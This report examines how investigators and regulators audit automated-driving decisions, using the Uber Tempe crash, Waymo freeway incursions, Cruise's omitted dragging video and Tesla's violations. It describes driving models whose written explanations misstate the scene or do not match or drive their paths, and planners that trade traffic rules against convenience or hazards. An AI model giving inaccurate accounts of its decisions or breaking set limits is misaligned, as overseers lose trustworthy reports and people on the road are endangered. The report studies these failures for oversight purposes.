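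The log also doesn't record why the weight on the solid line is 1.2. The car would have waited if the weight had been above about 1.9. The developer's change history might show that an engineer lowered it from 2.5 because passengers complained about delays, which would be a decision to break the rule for convenience. If the engineer lowered it because other drivers kept hitting cars that had stopped behind vans, the developer has a safety argument, which a regulator can check against crash records. The log entry would be the same in both cases. An automatic tuning program may also have set the weight to imitate human drivers. In that case, no document will contain a reason for the number, and the auditor has to examine what the program was rewarding.

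### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An ADS under development was driving, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's decisions from data Uber supplied.

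| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the ADS recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | About 44.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicted path is stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, predicted to be stationary |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
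| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible; software begins to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency began. The internal record shows that the planner generated this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact, for a right turn at the next junction. An auditor who had only the speed trace could easily mistake it for a reaction to the pedestrian.

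The record also shows why the software failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross, even though it detected her early. Whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer determine which way she was moving. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The last-second delay was also part of the design. Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking more abrupt than a set limit. It then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. If the braking the software allowed could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, but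 would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds is consistent with this account. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. The 7 m/s² limit therefore came from the software, though harder braking alone would have left almost no margin.

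The data showed when suppression began and ended, but the reason for it came from Uber, which told the NTSB it had been concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. That concern could have been about discomfort for the people inside or the danger of being hit from behind. Uber's records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. A safety motive is therefore plausible, but a document from the time of the decision would be better evidence than a statement made after a death.

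Uber removed the suppression after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests the delay had not been essential, but by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph and had made other changes to the software.

In interviews, several operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, which the crash log could not show. Uber could therefore have found the missing pedestrian prediction from its own staff's experience, before the crash made it visible in the data.

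Investigators could also check part of Uber's data against control modules fitted by Volvo, which built the car. The modules separately recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the crash, and their record of the car's motion matched Uber's. Such a comparison makes it harder for an operator to alter a speed trace unnoticed, but it can't verify the classifications or the planned actions, because only Uber's system recorded those.

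### When there are no cost terms to read

An end-to-end network is a learned policy that turns camera images directly into a path. Its log may contain the images, the path, the software version and millions of unlabeled internal values. Nothing in the log corresponds to the 4.8 penalty for the solid line, so an auditor has to change the images and see whether the path changes.

Some newer driving networks, called vision-language-action models, also write a short explanation. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, an open model with 10 billion parameters, writes a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red", then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. An auditor can take the sentence as the reason for the path only if it is a true account of the decision. It may describe the scene wrongly, disagree with the path or match a path that the model would have chosen anyway.

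Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations by hand against simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged 50 unreliable, usually because the text described something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Only 16 of 42 lane-change explanations were reliable. Of the 100 reliable explanations overall, 26 did not match the path that came with them.

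Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary traffic. A single annotator labelled most of the explanations for reliability. An automatic check for mismatches caught most of the unsafe paths but also raised many false alarms.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found a weaker match when they looked only at direction. In 155 scenes where Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side 71 times, slightly less often than chance. The test may exaggerate the problem because it compares the path's endpoint with the car's starting position, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right would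 count as a contradiction. Yu and colleagues avoid this error by measuring the path against the lane, which made their monitor more accurate.

### Whether the written reason affects the path

A text that matches the path may have had no part in choosing it, even if the model wrote the text first. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, explains that some produce both the text and the path from the same visual features.

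Researchers test whether a model's written explanation affects its driving by replacing the text while leaving the images unchanged. Manalu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each explanation to call for a different manoeuvre, then measured how far the driving model's path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by rewording that kept the meaning, and compared the rest with the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, the text influenced the path much less than the images did. Changing the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres.

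Another model, AutoVLA, shows why agreement between a model's text and its path is poor evidence that the text caused the path. AutoVLA's path went in the direction stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes. But deleting the text generally moved the path much more than changing its content did. The model seems to require some text in that position but to make little use of its meaning.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ORION, a research model whose explanations usually agreed with its driving. When they shuffled the words of an explanation that had made ORION slow down, the resulting nonsense slowed it by almost exactly the same amount. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much. An auditor reading the original explanation would have found a sensible reason for braking, but that reason had little to do with why the text made the car brake.

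The result for Alpamayo 1.5 was different. On an empty simulated road, inserting text about a car ahead reduced the distance the model had travelled after 5.9 seconds by 20.1 metres. Text telling it to accelerate increased the distance it planned to cover. The meaning of the text clearly affected the model's behaviour, at least in that simulator.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, report the opposite for the same model. When they replaced the model's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible behaviour, its path stayed the same. They tried this on only one scene, so the result shows that the text can be irrelevant, but not that it usually is. Nguyen and colleagues ran their test in CARLA, a simulator whose images differ from the real driving on which Nvidia trained Alpamayo. They warn that weaker visual information probably increased the text's influence, so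 their figures are upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues used 349 real driving events, so their result is the best guide of the three to how much the text matters on the road.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) found an apparently stronger link between explanation and path by disturbing the camera images of the older Alpamayo R1 in eight ways. When a disturbance changed the model's explanation, its path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. But a severe disturbance could change both without the explanation affecting the path. A sudden change in the explanation may therefore be a useful warning that something is wrong, even if it doesn't reveal the reason for a manoeuvre.

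Training can improve a planner's driving without improving its explanations. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared Alpamayo before and after a round of trial-and-error training on 200 samples. The paths often became more accurate even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with a second network that penalised reasoning which contradicted the scene, itself or the chosen action. This made the explanations more consistent, but they acknowledge that a model can write a perfectly consistent explanation while choosing its path in some other way.

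An auditor could instead question the model after an incident, for example by asking whether it would have stopped if the light had been red. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about causes in traffic scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. Models that answered better did not tend to drive more accurately.

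None of these experiments tested whether a model's stated reasons leave out a preference for saving time. A car that rolls through a stop sign might log "Proceed since the crossing is clear". That sentence could be true, and could even have influenced the path, without explaining why the car didn't stop. If regulators accepted such sentences as reasons, developers would also have an incentive to train models to produce lawful-sounding ones. The text is more useful for deciding what to test.

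### Running the scene again

To test a suggested reason by re-simulation, the operator loads the software and map the car was using, feeds in the recorded data and first runs the scene unchanged. If the software doesn't make the same choice as it did on the road, the reconstruction is missing something, and later comparisons will be unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar control by putting each model's own text back through their editing process. The path did not change in any of 24 experiments, so the later changes came from the new text and not from inserting it.

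For a car that crossed a solid line to pass a van, the operator could then run these tests:

| Possible reason | Change to the scene | Result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a cyclist | Remove the cyclist | Car stays in its lane |
| Saving time | Shorten the expected delay behind the van | Car waits |
| Mistaking the solid line for a broken one | Give the planner the correct marking | Car waits |
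| Following a remote instruction | Remove the instruction | Car waits |

In the invented log above, cutting the expected delay from 10 seconds to 5 would lower the cost of waiting from 10.5 to 5.5. Crossing would still cost 7.6, so the car would wait. The change in decision would confirm that the delay caused the crossing. The same test would work equally well on an end-to-end network if the operator could alter the images to show that the van was about to leave.

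Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause when two reasons are each sufficient. Suppose the car would have left its lane either to avoid the cyclist or to save time. If the operator only removes the cyclist or only shortens the delay, the other reason remains and the car still leaves its lane. The operator has to change both together to find that the car would then stay in its lane.

After the Tempe crash, Uber re-simulated the scene with software from September 2018. According to the company, this software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulated car avoided her. But the newer software no longer suppressed braking, and it also kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. The test therefore supports Uber's claim that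 the new version would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. To isolate the effect of suppressing braking, Uber would have had to re-simulate the scene using the software from the crash with only that function switched off.

To reproduce a past decision, an auditor has to rerun the exact software version that made it. An operator that updates its fleet every few weeks therefore has to archive each release, including the map, the sensor settings and any values that control random choices. If it keeps only the current release, a rerun shows how the current software would behave, which may differ from how the earlier version behaved. The NTSB recorded the version number in the Tempe car and found that Uber's other Volvos of the same model were using the same system.

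### How far to trust a rerun

The simulation also has to be realistic enough that the software behaves as it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty suburban route in CARLA, where it hallucinated speed bumps and animals and failed to finish the route in any of four attempts. An auditor who took that result at face value would conclude that the model was far too cautious.

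Editing the original camera images keeps more of the real scene but can leave traces of a removed object. Manalu and colleagues rejected edits with traces such as the red glow of a missing vehicle's tail lights. In every edit that passed, the explanations no longer mentioned the removed object, but the models' paths didn't always match the new explanations. A planner that works from a list of objects is easier to test because the operator can delete one entry.

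Scenes built from driving logs can have the opposite problem of containing too little. Smirnova and colleagues note that simulators using such scenes often lack most traffic signs and road markings. If the software relied on a sign that the reconstruction leaves out, its behaviour in the rerun does not show whether it would obey that sign.

In a simple replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements even when the simulated car does something new. If the car passed the van in reality but waits in the simulation, the driver behind may hit the simulated car, because that driver had no reason to brake in the recording. The operator can replace that driver with a model that reacts, but the result then depends on how the model brakes.

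Investigators can deal with part of this uncertainty by simulating a range of conditions, as Volvo did for the Tempe crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle to test whether its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off, would have helped. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The range is more informative than a single run, but in all 20 Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The results can't show what would have happened if she had stopped or the sensors had missed her.

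Learned simulators, which generate the scene with a neural network, may also be least accurate in the cases an auditor most wants to examine. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) tested six of them on robot arms and found that they reproduced a movement less accurately the more it differed from the recorded one. If this also holds for driving, an auditor could trust a rerun that adds half a second of braking more than one in which the car takes another street.

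An auditor asking about the planner's reasons can often avoid these problems by looking only at the first new decision. Whether the planner waits depends on the scene at that moment, before other drivers have had time to respond. Predicting whether waiting would have ended safely requires a much longer and less certain simulation.

### A flight recorder for decisions

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal state data, so that investigators could find out how and why a machine caused an accident. Because it records continuously, a version for cars could also capture a car rolling through a stop sign at an empty crossing, which crash-triggered recorders miss.

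Storage space is a reasonable objection to recording everything. Veer and colleagues' planner considers 7,776 candidate paths, and saving ten cost terms for each, at four bytes a term and ten times a second, would take about 11 gigabytes an hour. Saving only the five best paths would take about 7 megabytes an hour. The recorder should also keep the best path that breaks no rule, even if it ranks outside the top five, because the auditor needs it to see what the car gave up by following the rules or gained by breaking them.

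An end-to-end network takes more storage to record because its camera images are the only readable record of what it was responding to. The operator could store all the images briefly, then keep only those from encounters where a rule checker flags a violation and from a random sample of lawful encounters for comparison.

Developers also have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a full set of weights could help a competitor copy years of tuning. That interest justifies restricting who sees the record, but not failing to make one. A developer could deposit each software release with an independent laboratory and let it run the tests. The developer could also give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The regulator could then detect tampering without holding the log.

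The risk of misleading explanations is harder to remove. If a recorder stored only Alpamayo's sentences, investigators would have a fluent account that, as the experiments above show, they can't rely on. Cost terms can also mislead if a filter determines the choice before scoring. If the inputs and software version are stored, investigators can test either kind of record by running the decision again.

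The comparison with aviation is also limited because the NTSB investigates to establish facts and prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and American law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. Uber supplied its data to that kind of inquiry. A company has more to lose from a recorder whose contents could support a fine or the loss of a permit, so a regulator that wants to use one for enforcement probably can't count on voluntary cooperation.

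## How California and US federal regulators obtain and use the data

Companies have little reason to volunteer records that they expect to support a fine, so regulators depend on what they can compel. Two American agencies hold most of that power. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants the permits that automated driving systems need in the state, and it can restrict or withdraw them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not license driving, but it can order companies to report crashes and press them to recall vehicles or software it considers unsafe. Only NHTSA routinely collects crash data on driver assistance, because California's permit rules exclude those systems.

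### California's routine reports

California rewrote its rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for the deployment permit it needs to put its vehicles into public service.

The company's reporting duties change with each stage. The table is based on the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

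| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within 5 days, then updates and a monthly report | Same | Same |
| Mileage | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Immobilised vehicles | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, if a person had to take over |

None of these reports covers speeding, following distance or traffic violations that don't end in a crash. If a fleet of robotaxis drove at 45 mph in every 35 mph zone for three months without a crash, its quarterly reports might show only the miles driven. The report on system failures would not show the speeding either, because it covers failures that made a person in the driver's seat take over, and a driverless taxi has nobody in that seat.

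Hard braking is the most informative evidence of how a car drives. A car that follows too closely has to brake harder when the one ahead slows, so a planner that tailgates should produce more hard-braking events. Other drivers who cut in front of the car would also cause them. Section 227.66 of the testing rules sets the threshold for a reportable event.

Under the California DMV's order, a company that applies to deploy must submit its braking events from the previous 12 months, but after it gets the permit it reports braking only for any vehicles it still tests. The reports therefore leave out a great deal of driving. According to a California State Assembly paper, all companies together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo, described there as the only company with a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles over a longer period that began in 2023.

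Privately owned vehicles will be even harder to check. Their manufacturers must report immobilisations and system failures but don't have to give the time, the location or the vehicle's identification number. Without the location, the DMV can't look up which traffic rules applied.

Collision reports contain the most detail, but they are a poor guide to compliance. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 by early October 2026. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and the Waymo was standing still in 82 of them. Those 82 crashes are of little use for judging whether the car obeys speed limits, and the rise since 2024 is partly due to a larger fleet.

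### Notices from the police

Police notices of noncompliance, available since 1 July 2026, can capture some of the violations that the routine reports leave out. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), if the car is empty, the officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, then leaves it where the car's registration and insurance papers are kept. The officer can also hand it to a company employee who comes to the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the company's address.

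The company then has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving seemed to put other people at risk of injury. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses the deadline. Both limits run from "receipt", and the memo doesn't say whether a company receives a notice when the officer leaves it in an empty car or when an employee finds it. The DMV also relies on companies to forward notices about themselves, so it would need police records to check that they forwarded them all.

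The recordings that accompany a notice can miss the violation because the audio and video specified in the rules start when the stop begins, after the car has run the red light or made the illegal turn. The DMV may ask for more. To learn why the car broke the rule, it would need to ask for recordings from before the stop, along with records of the objects the software had detected and the paths it had considered.

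A DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald that the department reviews each notice, investigates if necessary and decides what remediation, if any, is needed. He called the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior", which suggests that a notice is more like a fault report than a speeding ticket.

There appears to be no public count of the notices issued so far or of the DMV's responses to them. Waymo's parking tickets are much easier to track because San Francisco issues them itself. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* used city data to count 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, a rise from about 80 a week to about 145.

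Even a complete count of notices would partly reflect where the police were. Suppose one fleet rolls through 1,000 stop signs a month and officers see one violation in 500, while another rolls through 200 and officers see one in 20. The first fleet gets 2 notices and the second gets 10, although the first broke the rule five times as often. Notices can show that a type of violation occurs, but comparing companies requires data on how many stop signs each fleet reached.

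### What the DMV can ask for and restrict

The California DMV has its best opportunity to get such data when a company applies to deploy, or when a company with a permit asks to change its operating parameters. In both cases, the DMV's order lets it request any additional information it considers necessary to assess safety. The order doesn't require companies to report how many stop signs their fleets reached and how many they failed to stop at, or how often their cars exceeded the speed limit in free-flowing traffic, but the DMV could ask for these figures.

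Applicants must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles are safe, and the DMV may consult outside experts about it. An expert could compare a sample of raw logs with the company's summary, but the company would still choose the evidence unless the DMV specified the sample.

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a permit it has already granted, where before it could only suspend the permit or leave it alone. The DMV can now limit the size of a fleet or where, how fast and in what weather it operates. Anyone can see a robotaxi on a road it is barred from, but the routine reports would not show whether a fleet kept to a 35 mph cap, so the DMV would also have to order speed data to enforce the cap.

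Local emergency officials can also message a company to declare a temporary no-go zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Compliance is unusually easy to audit because the message has a timestamp and the cars record their positions.

The DMV can revoke a permit if operating the vehicles poses an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard". Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The department therefore has wide discretion, and a company can't know in advance how many violations would justify revocation.

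### Waymo off the freeways

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in California, using its power to restrict where they operate. The events that led to the order began in the spring. The most detailed account of them is Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The filing lists thirteen cases in which a Waymo car entered a freeway construction zone. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began installing new software on 16 June. Waymo says its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but press reports say they returned in July.

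The form's field for the cause of the defect is blank, but according to the description of the defect, the cars entered the zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first explanation concerns the planner's priorities and the second is a perception error. The filing does not specify which applied to which car.

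Avoiding a hazard is different from seeking convenience, and even resembles the exception in California's certificate for violations that safety makes necessary, although Waymo itself judged the priority wrong. But the filing doesn't name the hazards. A lorry drifting into the car's lane would be a safety reason for moving between the cones, but if the planner had scored a queue of slow traffic as something to avoid, the manoeuvre would look more like a preference for progress. The list of detected objects and the scores of the candidate paths for each of the seven cars could show which kind of hazard it was avoiding.

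In early November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV cited both incidents and based its finding of an imminent hazard on "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The DMV said these incursions happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work that followed the events in May.

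The best public evidence of the I-280 incident is a bystander's video. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the video drew more than 3.3 million views and shows the car speeding past stopped traffic, at one point with its turn signal on. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, also alleges that the car followed too closely. A video can support that allegation, but the operator's log would give the actual following distance.

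California's routine reports would probably not have shown the US 101 incidents. Waymo says the cars' entries into the closure caused no collision or injury, and nobody was in the driver's seat to take over. Unless a car got stuck there, the incidents would have added only mileage to the quarterly reports.

The San Francisco Business Times made the order public on 17 November, six days after it took effect. The order restricts Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, so Waymo may still test on freeways with a human driver. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways can change a robotaxi's routes and lengthen its trips, so the restriction has a commercial cost even though service continues on other streets.

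A finding of imminent hazard depends on what the cars did and might do again, so the DMV could act without first deciding whether the cause was perception, the planner's priorities or both. The cause matters more when Waymo asks the DMV to lift the restriction, which has no end date. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If the planner's priorities are at fault, better detection alone will not fix the problem, and the DMV would have to see what the planner does when avoiding a correctly detected closure conflicts with avoiding something else.

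Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they affect 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still developing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

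The published counts don't show whether the June update helped. Waymo listed 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn, but the two filings may not count the same kind of event. The fleet had also grown, and the freeway mileage for each period isn't public. The incidents aren't independent either. All 13 spring entries happened on three days, since each car that passes the same closure can make the same mistake. To judge the update, the DMV would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it.

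The other recall shows why the department should ask for internal records as well as video. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to, then drove forward and collided with another vehicle. On video, the car appears to disobey the officer, but Waymo says it moved only after cross-traffic blocked its view of the officer and the way ahead looked clear. The company finished installing a fix on 6 November.

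As of 1 December 2026, Waymo's driverless freeway trips remained suspended.

### What Cruise left out

The DMV will have to judge Waymo's corrections largely from data that Waymo supplies. The DMV learned how risky this can be in 2023 from its dealings with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph.

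Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the company showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October.

Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that employees had tried to play all of it but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted playback. The employees knew about the dragging but did not point it out because they expected the officials to notice it in the video. On either account, the officials saw only what Cruise's equipment played for them.

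Cruise's logs also recorded why the car moved a second time. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying put. A video that stopped too early would have left out both the dragging and the error behind it. California's crash recorder would not have helped either, because the required recording covers only the 30 seconds before a collision.

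Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its crash reports to NHTSA. In September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty under a consent order with the agency. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000 under a deferred-prosecution agreement. The consent order also required Cruise, but no other company, to report traffic citations and observed violations, which California's routine reports lack.

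The penalties came about a year after the crash, and only because another source had revealed the omission. A regulator can depend less on the operator by asking for the raw file instead of a presentation, and by specifying in advance when the file must start and end. After a crash, the file should run until the car has stopped for good and someone has taken charge of it. The record of a violation at an empty stop sign is harder to protect in this way, because there may be no victim, police report or second agency to contradict the company.

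### Federal crash reports

Cruise filed its false report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. NHTSA revised the order in June 2025, and California told companies in an April 2026 memo to align their collision reports with the revised version. The order covers a crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched off just before impact.

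The order asks more of automated driving systems than of driver assistance:

| Crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Lesser crash with damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
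| Traffic violation without a crash | No report | No report |

The June 2025 version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order gives companies five days to report serious crashes, up from one in earlier versions. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential. The public may then learn that an automated vehicle hit another car at an intersection, but not whether the automated vehicle had run a red light.

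Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts criticised gaps in the federal data in June 2026. The federal order does not require companies to report violations that don't involve a crash, or the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. California collects mileage for vehicles with state permits, but not for driver assistance.

NHTSA can obtain far more through its power to investigate safety defects. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it can demand records from the manufacturer, and may go on to an engineering analysis and a recall. The records it demands can include data from the operator log, such as the video and planned paths it requested from Waymo for the school-bus incidents. A manufacturer that itself decides a safety defect exists must report it within five working days.

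An NHTSA investigation has to concern a safety risk, because traffic codes are mostly state law. NHTSA treated Tesla's rolling stops as a safety risk even though Tesla knew of no crashes they had caused. The case against a fleet that drives 3 mph over the limit on empty roads would be weaker, since the agency would have to show that the practice was dangerous, not just illegal. California's DMV can instead rely on the certification that the vehicles are designed to obey the law.

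### The investigation of Tesla's traffic violations

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 in October 2025, after reports that Teslas using Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws. The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles. Because Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, California's notices and permit restrictions did not apply to it.

NHTSA started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports mainly described vehicles driving through red lights and entering the wrong lane, including lanes for oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with state authorities to confirm that the problem was repeatable, and Tesla then took action at that intersection. A repeated failure in one place suggests a map or perception error more than a general tendency to run red lights, though failures at other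 intersections could have a different cause.

By December 2025, NHTSA had at least 80 reports, of which 62 were reportedly complaints from drivers, 14 came from Tesla and 4 came from the media. More than three-quarters of the known cases depended on a driver noticing the violation, blaming the software and reporting it to the government. Drivers who choose a fast profile because they like it may be less inclined to complain when the car speeds. NHTSA's sample is probably better for studying frightening violations, such as running a red light, than violations that save the driver time.

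NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars had the software and how much drivers used it, and requested complaints, crash reports and legal claims. The usage figures are needed to estimate a violation rate, because 80 reports could come from a very large number of intersections. Even accurate figures would give only a minimum rate, since nobody knows how many drivers saw a violation and did not report it.

Investigators need to know what colour the software detected and what path it planned to establish why a Tesla went through a red light. They also need the driver's pedal and steering inputs, because the driver may have pressed the accelerator. They can rarely get any of this from a complaint, because the driver saw only the light and what the car did.

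Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. The company asked for more time, saying it still had more than 8,000 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day. NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February. More than four months after opening the investigation, it had not yet decided whether the software was defective.

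## Approval, monitoring and licensing in Europe, Britain and China

NHTSA opens its investigations after the vehicles are on the road. In the European Union, a manufacturer must first convince a public authority that its ADS is safe, and Britain and China also examine companies before their vehicles enter service. An authority that studies the design early might find violations that nobody would report.

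Suppose a fleet drives at 55 km/h on one in every fifty clear stretches of road with a 50 km/h limit. It has never crashed, and no passenger has complained. This case tests whether the authority in each regime could discover the speeding without a tip-off.

### What the EU examines before approval

Type approval is official certification of a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how it works for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The rules cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers have been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the earlier regulation. The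 Commission is lifting that limit first for automated parking, at speeds of up to 30 km/h.

Under the EU regulation, an ADS must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, respect speed limits and keep an appropriate distance from other road users. This duty has no safety exception like the one in California's certificate. However, the regulation gives the highest priority to protecting human life, which would support crossing a solid line to avoid a child. It also requires the ADS to avoid disrupting traffic, "in an appropriate safety oriented way". A manufacturer might cite that phrase to defend keeping up with faster cars, but it would not justify speeding on a clear road.

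To gain approval, the manufacturer gives the authority a description of the system, including every input it uses and how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. If engineers had deliberately let the vehicle exceed the speed limit by 5 km/h, that should appear in the description. The manufacturer keeps the more sensitive analysis, which covers how the system complies with national traffic rules when making decisions. The authority can inspect this analysis at the time of approval and later, for example at the manufacturer's engineering offices.

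The authority assesses the safety argument through spot checks. These could find a written tolerance, but they are less likely to find an undocumented driving pattern that comes from the weights in a cost function or the training of a learned policy.

The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning the processes and staff training it uses to manage safety from design to retirement. A manufacturer that passes receives a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check again at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not address immediately. The regulation requires auditors to have expertise in two engineering safety standards and their links to cybersecurity, but not in traffic law. An auditor could confirm that a company has a good procedure for handling reports of speeding without measuring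 how often its vehicles speed.

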